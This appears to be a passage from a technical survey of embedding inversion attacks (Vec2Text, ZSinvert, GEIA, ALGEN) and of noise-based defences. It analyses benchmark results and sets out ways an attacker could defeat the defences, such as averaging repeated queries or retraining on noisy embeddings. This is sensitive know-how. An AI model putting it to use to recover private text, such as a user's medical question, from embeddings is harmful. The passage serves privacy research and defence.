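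A real search involves many rival texts, so a single pairwise probability isn't enough to predict the outcome. The expected number of rivals that beat the true text is the sum of their individual probabilities. Replacing one token in a 32-token text gives about a million variants. If they all had a cosine of 0.99 with the original, the chance that any of them would beat it at σ = 0.01 would be below one in a million. If they all had a cosine of 0.999, about 13,000 would beat it. The outcome therefore depends on how closely the encoder packs similar texts together.

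The attacker can rule out many of these rivals because they are not plausible English. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a proof of the best way to choose from a finite list under Gaussian noise, for attackers who try to identify a training record from a noisy model. Applied to embeddings, the rule is to choose the text with the highest value of

log p(x) − ‖y − f(x)‖² / 2σ²,

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker gave the text before seeing the embedding. At σ = 0.01, a rival with a cosine of 0.999 is on average 10 units worse on the second term. To make up for this, it would have to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the true text in advance. At a cosine of 0.9999 the gap is one unit, and a factor of 2.7 is enough.

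The attacker should therefore rely more on the language model as the noise grows. ZSinvert ranks the model's proposals by cosine, so it does not adjust for noise in this way. Zero2Text combines the two scores, but it sets their weights by the accuracy of W, which does not depend on the noise in the target. An attack that used the noise scale in its scoring might do better than either.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested a related defence inside language models by adding Gaussian noise to the internal vectors that a model computes while reading a text. The attacker chose the closest match from a list of about 50,000 texts that included the true one, so the experiment tested matching but not search. Bell tried 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise. None both limited the attacker to 50% correct matches and left the model's top next-token prediction unchanged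 at least half the time.

Bell also tested noise concentrated in 128 directions, chosen to confuse the attacker while degrading the model only a little. In one test on Mistral-7B, an attacker using ordinary distance picked the right text out of 500 only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise shapes that degraded the model equally. When the attacker knew the noise's shape and gave the noisy directions less weight, the success rate rose to 100%. These vectors have a different use from search embeddings, so the numbers do not carry over to search. But the experiment shows that a matching attack can fail merely because the attacker used the wrong distance.

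### When the encoder's answers are noisy too

Wang and colleagues study a setup in which the embeddings of the attacker's guesses also come back with fresh noise. Even the true text's embedding is then about 0.39 away from the target instead of 0.28, because the two embeddings carry independent noise.

Let D be the distance between the clean embeddings of the true text and the rival. The rival's squared distance from the target exceeds the true text's by D² on average, but this difference now has a standard deviation of

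√(12dσ⁴ + 8D²σ²).

For unit-length embeddings with d = 768, σ = 0.01 and a cosine of 0.99, D² is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.0104. The rival now wins about 2.7% of the time, up from less than one in a trillion. At a cosine of 0.999, it wins 42% of the time, so a single comparison is little better than chance.

An attacker can recover most of this loss by averaging repeated answers. Submitting each candidate ten times lowers the error rate at a cosine of 0.99 to below one in a million, but requires ten times as many queries. A service could prevent averaging by always returning the same noisy vector for the same text. But if it had also produced the target this way, submitting the true text would return the target exactly and confirm the guess.

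Noisy answers also disrupt the search before it reaches any complete text. Beam search must choose between partial texts with similar scores. Suppose two of them have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.7 with the true text. With a clean encoder, noise in the target changes the gap between their scores by about 0.003. If the encoder also adds fresh noise to both answers, the change grows to about 0.01, so the attack discards the better beginning more often. It can recover a discarded beginning only by chance or in a later paraphrase round.

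### Noise tests with a clean encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on noisy target embeddings but let the attack query a clean encoder. On GTR-base, token F1 was 52.3 out of 100 at σ = 0.001, 53.8 at σ = 0.01 and 32.2 at σ = 0.1. There is no sign that raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 hurt the attack, though the small rise in F1 is no reason to think it helped. The drop at σ = 0.1 fits the table above, where rivals with a cosine of 0.99 begin to win often.

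Zero2Text shows a similar pattern on a different encoder. Kim and colleagues protected the target embeddings with noise from metric differential privacy. One mechanism they used adds noise with an average length of d/epsilon. OpenAI's embeddings have d = 1,536 dimensions, so we can convert this to the σ of Gaussian noise of the same length.

| epsilon/d | Average length of noise | Equivalent Gaussian σ | ROUGE-L of Zero2Text |
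|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.026 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.051 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.10 | 13.8 |

The equivalent values of σ are calculated from the formula, but the reported cosines support them. Noise of length 1 should multiply the cosine between the reconstruction and the target by about 0.71. The measured cosine fell from 0.686 to 0.482, a factor of 0.70.

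At the equivalent of σ = 0.013, Zero2Text kept 94% of its score. At about σ = 0.1, it kept 54%, close to the 60% that ZSinvert kept between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. The scores cannot fall to zero, because any two English passages on medicine share some words. In another test with random noise of unstated size, ROUGE-L was still 9.7. So the strongest noise in the table removed most of what the embedding contributed, but noise small enough to keep search usable removed very little.

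### The 2026 rerun of ZSinvert

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran ZSinvert on GTR-base at σ = 0.01. Token F1 was 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1 (15 on Zhang and colleagues' scale), and BLEU was 0.013. The embeddings of the reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.857 with those of the true texts. The attack also did poorly on five other collections, ranging from news to medical exam questions, where F1 was between 0.13 and 0.19.

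The gap between cosine and word overlap was even wider on GTE-base, where ZSinvert reached a cosine of 0.964 but an F1 of only 0.119. Wang and colleagues' decoder-based attack reached a lower cosine on the same encoder (0.856) but a much higher F1 (0.634). If an encoder gives all its embeddings a large shared component, even loosely related texts can have a high cosine, so cosine alone is weak evidence of how much text the attacker has recovered. Because word overlap can miss leaked meaning, Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge what leaked.

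Several differences between the two experiments could have contributed to the gap:

- Zhang and colleagues' attacker could embed its guesses without noise, while Wang and colleagues' attacker received noisy answers.
- Wang and colleagues trained ZSinvert's correcting model on noisy data.
- The test texts differed. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from a mixture of Google queries, Bing search passages and posts on Yahoo Answers.
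- The relative noise may have differed, since Wang and colleagues apparently did not rescale the vectors to length 1.
- The beam width, the number of paraphrase rounds and the way of splitting texts into tokens for F1 may also have differed.

Neither experiment changed these factors one at a time. Wang and colleagues report no run of ZSinvert on clean embeddings, which would have shown how much of the low score was due to noise. If their version had scored 15 without noise too, the implementation or the test texts would explain the low score.

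### Which part of the attack noise breaks

The cause of the gap is unknown, but the published averages show that the attack's objective still strongly favoured the right answer for the typical text in the rerun. On GTR-base, a cosine of 0.857 and a vector length of 0.64 put the typical reconstruction 0.34 away from the true text's embedding. If the attacker had compared the two with a clean encoder, noise at σ = 0.01 would have had to exceed 17 standard deviations for the reconstruction to score better than the true text. With one noisy embedding of each text, the margin is still about nine standard deviations, and about six on GTE-base. The margin may have been smaller for some texts.

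The attack therefore failed to reach the true text, or one close to it, even though the true text would have scored higher. The search may have dropped the right beginning early, or the language model may never have produced the right words. The correcting model may also have made the wording worse, because it was trained on particular kinds of rough guess and noise can lead the search to produce different ones. Scoring the output before and after correction would separate these possibilities, as would adding the true text to the final candidates and checking that it scores highest.

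Noise that only makes the search fail protects less than noise that damages the objective, because an attacker can widen the beam, run more paraphrase rounds or average repeated queries without any change in the noisy embedding. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a search with a clean encoder still works at σ = 0.01. Noise has to be several times stronger before it seriously damages the objective, and even at σ = 0.1, where retrieval no longer works, ZSinvert recovered enough words for an F1 of 32.

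## Vec2Text: why noise breaks a trained correction loop

ZSinvert generates text with a general language model not trained for the target encoder. Vec2Text instead uses two models trained for one specific encoder. The first writes a complete guess from the embedding, and the second repeatedly corrects it. Morris and colleagues trained both models on clean embeddings, so noise can make them fail even when the true text is still the closest match to the noisy embedding.

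### The first guess and the corrector

The first model is a learned decoder. Morris and colleagues trained it on five million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, to reconstruct each passage from its GTR-base embedding. They built it from T5-base, a small language model that turns a sequence of word vectors into text. An embedding is a single vector, so a small neural network first expands it into 16 vectors, which T5 processes as if they were word vectors.

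The first guess often has the right subject but wrong details. The attacker embeds it and gives the second model, called the corrector, four inputs:

- the target embedding
- the embedding of the guess
- the difference between those two vectors
- the words of the guess

Separate networks expand each of the three vectors into 16, so the corrector processes 80 vectors for a 32-token guess. It then writes a complete new text. The attacker embeds that text and repeats the step, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

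Morris and his co-authors ran the first decoder on the training passages, embedded its guesses and trained the corrector to write the true passage from each guess. The corrector learned which changes in wording go with which differences between embeddings. They trained it on only one correction per passage, but it also works when an attacker runs it repeatedly.

One example in the Vec2Text paper is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but the wrong town and a birth date of 11 August 1974. The second had the right year and profession, the third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth was exact.

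The strongest version of Vec2Text adds a beam search that holds up to eight complete texts, unlike ZSinvert's beam, which holds unfinished ones. In each round, the corrector proposes eight revisions of each text. The attacker embeds all the revisions, up to 64, and keeps the eight distinct texts closest to the target for the next round.

### What correction adds on clean embeddings

On clean GTR embeddings, the first guesses had a BLEU score of 31.9 out of 100, and none was exact. One correction raised BLEU to 50.7, 20 corrections to 83.9 and 50 corrections to 85.4. Beam search then raised BLEU to 97.3 and the share of exact matches from 41% to 92%.

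Vec2Text's word-for-word accuracy depends almost entirely on comparing the embeddings of its guesses with the target embedding, which is the step that noise disrupts. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never received the embeddings of its own guesses, it recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. More attempts alone do not explain the gain from correction. When the first decoder produced several guesses and the one with the closest embedding was chosen, BLEU rose only to 34.5. The first guess hardly matters either, since 20 corrections recovered 50.0% of the texts exactly when they started from random tokens and 51.6% when they started from the trained decoder's guess.

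Later researchers confirmed the clean results. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reports a BLEU score of 98.5 with the released GTR models. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found that the original experiment's code left out GTR's final layer and that 50.7% of the test passages also appeared in the training data. They corrected both errors, trained new models for half as long, and still reached a BLEU score of 96.4 and recovered 90.1% of the texts exactly.

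The missing layer matters more for search. The first ten results contained an answer for 71.8% of test questions with the layer and 63.4% without it. Its absence could also explain why the GTR vectors in Wang and colleagues' study, which builds on Vec2Text, seem to have lengths below 1, since an earlier layer's output need not have a standard length.

### Optimisation attack or learned decoder?

Vec2Text is both a learned decoder and an optimisation attack, because it adds a correction loop to the decoder. Unlike ZSinvert's search, this loop gets its proposals from a model trained on one encoder's embeddings.

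Papers classify Vec2Text by whichever part is relevant to their argument. Wang and colleagues call it "generative inversion". *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes the later correction steps as "further optimization". Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, groups it with Zero2Text because both write text one token at a time and repeatedly embed the result with the target encoder. That grouping is sensible for counting queries, but only Vec2Text needs a decoder trained for the target encoder.

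Much of the disagreement about noise arises because Vec2Text can be classed as either an optimisation attack or a generative attack. Jin and colleagues class it as an optimisation attack, so its collapse under noise supports their view that noise stops optimisation. But ZSinvert, which has no decoder trained on the target encoder, showed no measurable loss at σ = 0.01 when it could query a clean encoder. Someone who classes Vec2Text as a generative attack could equally conclude that noise stops learned decoders, although the usual test shows only that noise stops a decoder trained without it. We cannot draw either conclusion without knowing which part of Vec2Text failed.

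### The 2023 noise experiment

Morris and colleagues tested the defence on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality on BEIR, a standard set of search collections, with texts cut to 32 tokens.

| σ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of Vec2Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

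At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2% while BLEU fell to 13% of its original value.

According to one sentence in the paper, noise of 10⁻¹ preserves search quality and lowers BLEU by 10%. But in the table, noise of 0.1 destroys both search and reconstruction, so a defender who followed that sentence would make the search engine useless. The description fits the row for σ = 0.001, where BLEU falls from 80.4 to 72.3, so 10⁻¹ is almost certainly a misprint for 10⁻³.

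The experiment tested the defence against a static attacker, a setup its authors describe as a basic scenario. They ran the attack "given the noisy embedder", which suggests that the embeddings of the attacker's guesses also carried noise. GTR-base is an open model, so a real attacker could have embedded the guesses without noise.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reproduced the trend on 1,000 documents from each of five BEIR collections. BLEU was lower than in the original, probably because Vec2Text does worse on those collections even without noise. The reproduction used the released attack models, so it confirms the original measurement but is not evidence about a stronger attacker. Wang and colleagues trained new Vec2Text models on clean embeddings, using different texts, and found that noise at σ = 0.01 had a similar effect. BLEU fell from 62.5 to 13.5 on GTR-base and from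 43.9 to 8.5 on GTE-base.

The reproduction also found that Vec2Text is sensitive to text length. A model trained on OpenAI embeddings of passages up to 128 tokens long scored only 43.4 BLEU on passages cut to 32 tokens. Morris and his co-authors had reached 83.4 with a model trained for the shorter length. A low score under noise can therefore come partly from a length mismatch.

### Weaker protection for a multilingual encoder

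The same noise protects embeddings much less when they come from multilingual-e5-base, an open encoder. *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* compares this encoder with GTR-base on 12 BEIR collections, again with ten rounds of correction. The researchers trained one attack for GTR-base and three for the multilingual encoder, each on different texts. The table shows the effect of noise at σ = 0.01.

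| Encoder | Texts used to train the attack | Clean BLEU | Noisy BLEU | BLEU kept | Clean NDCG@10 | Noisy NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | English Wikipedia | 61.6 | 9.9 | 16% | 0.333 | 0.328 |
| multilingual-e5-base | English Wikipedia | 49.1 | 34.1 | 69% | 0.351 | 0.329 |
| multilingual-e5-base | English news and everyday texts | 41.7 | 35.5 | 85% | 0.351 | 0.329 |
| multilingual-e5-base | Texts in four languages | 26.8 | 23.1 | 86% | 0.351 | 0.329 |

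On the multilingual encoder, noise reduced search quality by about 6% and left most of the attack's score intact. When the researchers searched for documents in a different language from the query, noise hurt search more than the attack, with NDCG@10 falling by 12% and BLEU by 10%. Raising σ to 0.1 stopped the attack but also reduced search quality to almost nothing. A level in between might work better, but the researchers tested noise only in tenfold steps.

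They conclude that the noise defence works mainly for single-language encoders. The evidence is weak, because they compared only one encoder of each kind and trained each attack once. English-only encoders also differ widely in how much noise they need. Zhuang and colleagues tested DPR, an English encoder that they had trained to rank documents by dot product instead of cosine similarity. It needed σ = 0.1 to get roughly the effect that σ = 0.01 has on GTR. BLEU fell from 85.3 to 12.7, while the share of questions with an answer in the first ten results fell only from 74.8% to 73.0%.

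Zhuang and his co-authors suggest that the different similarity measure is responsible. This is plausible because an encoder trained with dot products can produce vectors much longer than 1, which makes noise at the same σ relatively smaller. But vector length alone does not explain the multilingual result, because longer vectors should have protected search too, and search suffered more on the multilingual encoder than on GTR. The two tests may have scaled the vectors differently, or search with that encoder may depend on smaller differences in score.

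### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained model can fail on an input that contains all the information it needs because the input looks different from its training data. Another defence shows how easily this happens to Vec2Text. Zhuang and colleagues multiplied every DPR embedding by a secret number, −2.6. This doesn't affect search and is easy to undo, yet BLEU fell from 85.3 to 1.1.

*Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models* proposes an even smaller change, which replaces the first coordinate of each embedding with a number that identifies the language of the text. The other 767 coordinates of a GTR embedding stay unchanged. Search quality did not change, but BLEU fell from 61.6 to 4.7, lower than with noise at σ = 0.01. Both scores are low because Vec2Text is fragile. An attacker who noticed the odd coordinate could replace it with its usual value and would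 lose very little.

Noise also produces unfamiliar inputs, although an attacker can't simply reverse it. Clean embeddings have 768 coordinates, but Wang and colleagues estimated from each embedding's 100 nearest neighbours that they vary locally in only about 48 dimensions. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all 768 directions, so by that estimate only about 6% of its squared length lies in directions where nearby clean embeddings differ much. The rest moves the vector to places where the decoder and the corrector had few or no training examples.

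This affects the attack before the first correction. On Wikipedia passages from a question-answering collection, the GTR attack in the multilingual study had a BLEU score of 27.2 with clean embeddings and no correction. On similar passages with noise at σ = 0.01, it scored 10.5 after ten corrections. The lower score suggests that noise did more than stop the corrector from improving a good first guess. Either the first guess was already much worse, or the corrections damaged it. Scoring the output after every round would show which of these happened.

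### A difference made mostly of noise

The corrector has a further problem, which gets worse as the guess improves. Suppose that a service adds fresh noise to every embedding it releases, including those of the attacker's guesses. Let z be the clean embedding of the hidden text and f(x̂) that of the current guess. The attacker receives z + ε₁ and f(x̂) + ε₂, and the corrector's difference input is

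(z + ε₁) − (f(x̂) + ε₂) = (z − f(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

The first part, z − f(x̂), is the true difference that the corrector needs. The second part is noise. In each coordinate, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and have variance σ². The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the noise in the difference has variance 2σ² and a typical length of

√(2σ²d) = √2 · σ√d.

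At σ = 0.01 and d = 768, this is 0.39, compared with 0.28 when only the target is noisy. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap".

With each successful correction, the true difference shrinks while the noise stays the same size. The next table shows how much of the observed difference's squared length comes from the true difference, for embeddings of length 1. In the third column, the attacker receives clean embeddings of its guesses, and in the fourth, noisy ones.

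| Cosine between guess and true text | Length of true difference | Share with clean answers | Share with noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.924 | 0.39 | 66% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 51% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the average cosine of the first guesses that Morris and colleagues used to train the GTR corrector. If the answers are noisy, noise already makes up half of the squared length at that stage. It makes up 88% by the time the cosine reaches 0.99, when only fine details may be wrong.

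When the guess is exactly right, the difference should be zero and the corrector should leave the text alone. With noisy answers, the difference still has a length of 0.39, the same length as the true difference for an average first guess in the training data. A corrector trained on clean embeddings has learned to make substantial changes when the difference is this large, so it may rewrite a correct text. If GTR's vectors are shorter than 1, as Wang and colleagues' figures imply, the noise is even larger relative to the true difference.

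Beam search is worse at filtering out bad revisions when embeddings are noisy. Vec2Text normally accepts a revision only if its embedding is closer to the target than the previous one. When every returned embedding contains fresh noise, a worse text can pass this test by chance. Choosing the best of 64 candidates makes this more likely, because the search favours texts whose noise happens to point towards the target.

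A difference that is mostly noise can still be informative. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only √2 · σ = 0.014, while at a cosine of 0.99 the true difference is 0.14 long, ten times as much. A corrector that focused on the directions in which plausible texts differ could still use the noisy difference, but training on clean embeddings does not teach it to ignore the other directions.

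### When the attacker can avoid the second noise

The doubling applies only if the attacker cannot get clean embeddings of its guesses. The attacker can get them if the encoder is open, or if it is commercial and customers add the noise themselves. Only the target is then noisy, so the noise in the difference has a length of 0.28.

If the service does add noise to every answer, the attacker can submit each guess n times and average the results. This reduces the variance of the noise in the guess's embedding to σ²/n, so the noise in the difference has a length of

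σ√(d(1 + 1/n)).

Ten copies reduce it from 0.39 to 0.29, close to the 0.28 possible with a clean encoder. A full Vec2Text attack with 50 rounds and 64 candidates per round embeds about 3,200 texts, so ten copies of each require about 32,000 queries. For 32-token texts, that is about a million tokens, or roughly 10 cents at the 2023 OpenAI price that Morris and colleagues quote. The cost would not deter an attacker, though the number of queries might attract attention.

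Neither method removes the noise in the target. Even with clean answers, the exact text still leaves a difference of 0.28. In training on clean embeddings, a difference of that size normally corresponds to a guess with a cosine of about 0.96, so the corrector may keep proposing unnecessary changes. But the rule for accepting revisions works much better with clean answers, because the true text then almost always scores higher than a noticeably different text. If the loop ever reaches the true text, it will probably keep it. A noise test that gives Vec2Text only noisy answers therefore underestimates an attacker who can run the encoder.

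### Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings

An attacker can also train Vec2Text on noisy embeddings so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Zhuang and colleagues tried this on DPR in 2024, adding the same Gaussian noise to Vec2Text's training embeddings. The table compares the original attack with the retrained one.

| Vec2Text trained on | BLEU on clean embeddings | BLEU on noisy embeddings | Token F1 on noisy embeddings | Exact matches on noisy embeddings |
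|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings | 85.3 | 12.7 | 45.5 | 0% |
| Noisy embeddings | 27.2 | 21.0 | 55.3 | 0.7% |

Retraining helped, but the attack still recovered very few texts exactly. Zhuang and co-authors concluded that noise remains an effective defence even when the attacker trains with it. Their results support that conclusion for this version of Vec2Text, on this encoder and at this noise level. They also suggest that unfamiliar inputs are not the whole problem, since a model trained on noisy inputs still did poorly.

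It is less clear that the missing words were unrecoverable. The retrained model also did badly on clean embeddings, scoring 27.2 BLEU where the original attack scored 85.3. Those embeddings contained enough information for a much better reconstruction, so the retrained model had apparently not learned to extract it. Its score of 21.0 on noisy embeddings may reflect the same weakness. The result also comes from a single retrained model, and scores can vary between experiments. The paper reports BLEU scores of 79.2 and 85.3 in two comparisons for what appears to be the same encoder without noise.

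Retraining with noise also leaves the corrector's design unchanged. The corrector still receives the difference between the noisy target embedding and the embedding of the current guess. As the guess improves, noise makes up a larger share of that difference, and the corrector must learn from examples which parts to ignore. Wang and colleagues likewise found only a modest gain from noisy training on GTR-base, but they recovered far more text when they removed part of the noise before passing the embeddings to the decoder and corrector.

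## Learned decoders and the direct comparison under noise

Vec2Text's corrector compares the target with the embedding of its own guess, so noise can cause errors in every round. A learned decoder without a correction loop generates text from the noisy embedding in a single pass, without this comparison. Jin and colleagues report that such a decoder still works at σ = 0.01, the noise scale at which Vec2Text fails.

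### How GEIA turns a vector into a sentence

In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, Li, Xu and Song (2023) introduced the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), the decoder that Jin and colleagues tested. GEIA is a language model that receives the embedding as if it were the first word of a sentence. The attacker needs texts similar to the ones they hope to recover, together with the embeddings of those similar texts.

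A language model such as GPT-2 represents every word of its input as a vector. If those vectors differ in size from the embedding, a linear layer converts the embedding to the right size, for example from 768 numbers to 1,280:

h = A f(x) + b.

The attacker puts the converted embedding h in front of the text's word vectors. The matrix A and vector b are trained together with the language model, while the encoder stays unchanged.

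At each position, the model predicts the next word wᵢ from h and the words before it. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σ log P(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁).

During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, even where it would have predicted the wrong ones. If the text is "I love hiking" and the model gives "hiking" a probability of 0.25 after "I love", that word adds −ln 0.25 = 1.39 to the loss. A model that ignored the embedding might give it a probability of 0.001, which would add 6.9. Using the embedding therefore reduces the loss most where the earlier words are a poor guide to the next one.

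To invert a new embedding, the attacker runs a beam search. Jin and colleagues' version keeps five partial texts, extends each with its five most probable next words, and keeps the five results with the highest total log-probability. ZSinvert also uses a beam search, but it ranks partial texts by embedding them and comparing the results with the target embedding. GEIA ranks partial texts by the language model's probabilities and sends no queries to the encoder during the attack.

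The noise therefore enters GEIA only once, through the target. The disadvantage is that GEIA has no way to notice and correct a mistake.

### What GEIA recovers without noise

Li and colleagues tested GEIA on five encoders and two collections of short texts. PersonaChat contains casual conversation, with sentences averaging about 12 words. QNLI contains text from Wikipedia, with sentences averaging 18 words. The team trained a separate decoder for each encoder and collection, so every decoder was trained on text in the same style as the text it had to recover.

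On PersonaChat, GEIA's token F1 was between 53 and 63 out of 100, while two older attacks that predict unordered words scored between 23 and 41. The older attacks mostly recovered common words such as "I" and "to". GEIA recovered between 28% and 56% of the named entities, such as people and places, while the older attacks recovered less than 1%. On QNLI, GEIA's F1 fell to between 34 and 37, and it recovered 15% to 18% of the named entities.

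A fluent language model can match some words of a short chat message by guessing. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained another GPT-2 on the same conversations and gave it the first word of each sentence but no embedding. Its ROUGE-1 score, the share of the original's words that it recovered, was 13. When also given the preceding conversation, it scored 23, while GEIA scored between 60 and 72. Most of GEIA's success on these conversations therefore came from the embedding.

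GEIA tends to recover the topic of a sentence but lose the specifics. For one QNLI question about the population of Fresno, most outputs resembled "What was the population of the city in 2010?" Seven of ten attempts missed the city's name, even though the embeddings had no noise.

The attack did far worse on the 32-token Wikipedia passages that Vec2Text is known for recovering. Morris and colleagues ran a GPT-2 decoder of this kind on clean GTR embeddings of these passages. It scored a BLEU of 1.0 out of 100 and recovered no passage exactly. Its token F1 was 47, so it produced many of the right tokens but almost none of the right phrases. Vec2Text's first decoder, which also works in one pass, reached a BLEU of 31.9 on the same passages before any correction.

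### ALGEN: one decoder for many encoders

GEIA needs a new decoder for every encoder, and Li and colleagues trained theirs on well over 100,000 texts. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the number of embeddings the attacker must obtain from the victim's encoder. The attacker trains one decoder on its own embeddings, then translates the victim's embeddings into a form this decoder can use.

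The attacker first takes an open encoder and trains a decoder to invert it. Chen and colleagues used 150,000 public sentences and FLAN-T5, a small open language model, and training took three hours on one GPU. The attacker then obtains b texts with their embeddings from the victim's encoder, and embeds the same texts with its own. If the rows of E_V are the victim's embeddings and the rows of E_A are the attacker's, the map that minimises the squared error is

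W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A.

To invert a stolen embedding, the attacker multiplies it by W and passes the result to the decoder. Zero2Text fits a similar map in the opposite direction. When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, the inverse in the formula does not exist, so the attacker uses a generalised inverse, which gives the smallest W that fits the pairs exactly.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN had ROUGE-L scores of 38 to 46 on six encoders, including 41 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The decoder scored 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so even a perfect map would leave many errors. Vec2Text models that Chen and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 pairs scored at most 17 on the four encoders they tried. The comparison favours ALGEN, because its decoder was trained on 150,000 sentences while Vec2Text had no other training data for the task.

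Chen and colleagues also call an attack with a single pair partially successful, because it reached a ROUGE-L of about 10. Random vectors scored 7, so one pair gives the attacker very little. Thirty pairs were enough to exceed 20.

### ALGEN under noise and other defences

Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the victim's embeddings and rescaled the results to length 1. The next table shows the effect on two encoders, GTR and OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002. The accuracy figures are for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gives about 33%.

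| σ | ROUGE-L on GTR | Accuracy with GTR (%) | ROUGE-L on ada-002 | Accuracy with ada-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 74.5 |
| 0.001 | 36.5 | 60.0 | 37.9 | 74.5 |
| 0.01 | 34.4 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 67.0 |
| 0.05 | 22.3 | 46.5 | 20.6 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.4 | 50.5 | 18.7 | 44.0 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 30.5 | 11.9 | 30.5 |

A random vector scored 12.4 on these texts. ALGEN kept about 90% of its advantage over that baseline at σ = 0.01 and between 30% and 40% at σ = 0.05. The accuracies come from 200 test items, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and some of the rises and falls are due to chance.

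Two other defences in the study transform the embedding without adding noise. One shuffles its coordinates, and the other, a watermarking method called WET, multiplies it by a matrix. On GTR they reduced ROUGE-L only to 31.0 and 35.6. A map fitted to unshuffled embeddings would be useless on shuffled ones, so the attacker must have fitted the map W to pairs that already carried the defence. ALGEN is therefore adaptive in a limited way, because it refits the map for each defence but keeps the same decoder.

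The shuffling result is also a reason for caution about the experiment's precision. If every embedding is shuffled the same way, refitting W undoes the shuffle completely. The mapped vectors were as close to their targets as before, with an average cosine of 0.928 in both cases, but ROUGE-L dropped by six points. Something else in the experiment must have caused that drop, which is twice as large as the drop from noise at σ = 0.01.

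If the attacker also fitted W to noisy pairs, as seems likely, the fit suppresses some of the noise. Before rescaling, noise in b training vectors adds bσ² on average to each diagonal entry of E_VᵀE_V, which has the same effect as the penalty in Zero2Text's ridge regression. With 1,000 pairs and σ = 0.01, this penalty is 0.1. For unit-length embeddings with 768 dimensions, the diagonal entries average 1.3, so a typical direction keeps about 93% of its weight. A direction in which the clean embeddings' standard deviation is a tenth as large has an entry of 0.013 and keeps only 12%. The map therefore ignores most of the noise in directions that carry little information about the text. At σ = 0.1 the penalty is 10, and even a typical direction keeps only 12%.

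Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences works, but their results for metric differential privacy don't support this. When they used the two mechanisms of Du and colleagues with epsilon between 1 and 12, ALGEN's ROUGE-L fell to between 10.9 and 13.4 on every encoder. A random vector scored 12.4, so the attack recovered essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues treat the remaining score as leakage because it is more than a quarter of the score without protection. They also report that classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy at epsilon = 12, but they did not test search.

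### The comparison by Jin and colleagues

The claim that noise stops optimisation attacks but not learned decoders comes from a preliminary experiment by Jin and colleagues. They represent optimisation attacks by Vec2Text and learned decoders by GEIA, and report the outcome as ticks and crosses:

| σ | Optimisation attack | Learned decoder | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | works | works | works |
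| 0.01 | fails | works | works |
| 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

For GEIA they also published scores at σ = 0.01. The following table shows their results on MS MARCO, a collection of questions typed into the Bing search engine. BLEU-2 is a version of BLEU that counts only single words and pairs of adjacent words, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The decoder was GPT-2 Large, and the encoders were large or base versions of four open models.

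| Encoder | Clean BLEU-2 | Noisy BLEU-2 | Clean exact match | Noisy exact match | Exact matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 | 0.691 | 0.605 | 0.338 | 0.221 | 65% |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 100% |
| MPNet | 0.622 | 0.588 | 0.248 | 0.204 | 82% |
| RoBERTa | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 80% |

A few of the published numbers look like misprints. For RoBERTa, noise lowers BLEU-2 but raises ROUGE from 0.537 to 0.558. The two measures move in opposite directions on PersonaChat as well as here, and swapping the two noisy values would make both fall. The exact-match rates show no such inconsistency. They also fall on PersonaChat, from 0.184 to 0.143 for Sentence-T5 and by less for the others.

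The noise reduced search quality only slightly. Across the four encoders and three collections, the largest loss in NDCG@5 was 3%, for Sentence-T5 on a fact-checking collection. Jin and colleagues added noise only to the queries, which changes rankings less than adding it to the documents.

In one of their examples, the user's question was "what can you eat when you have an attack of diarrhea". GEIA produced "what can you eat when you have diarrhea" from the clean embedding and "what can you eat when you have severe diarrhea" from the noisy one. Both versions reveal the user's medical problem, and the noisy one scored slightly higher, with a BLEU-2 of 0.65 against 0.64, because it is closer in length to the original.

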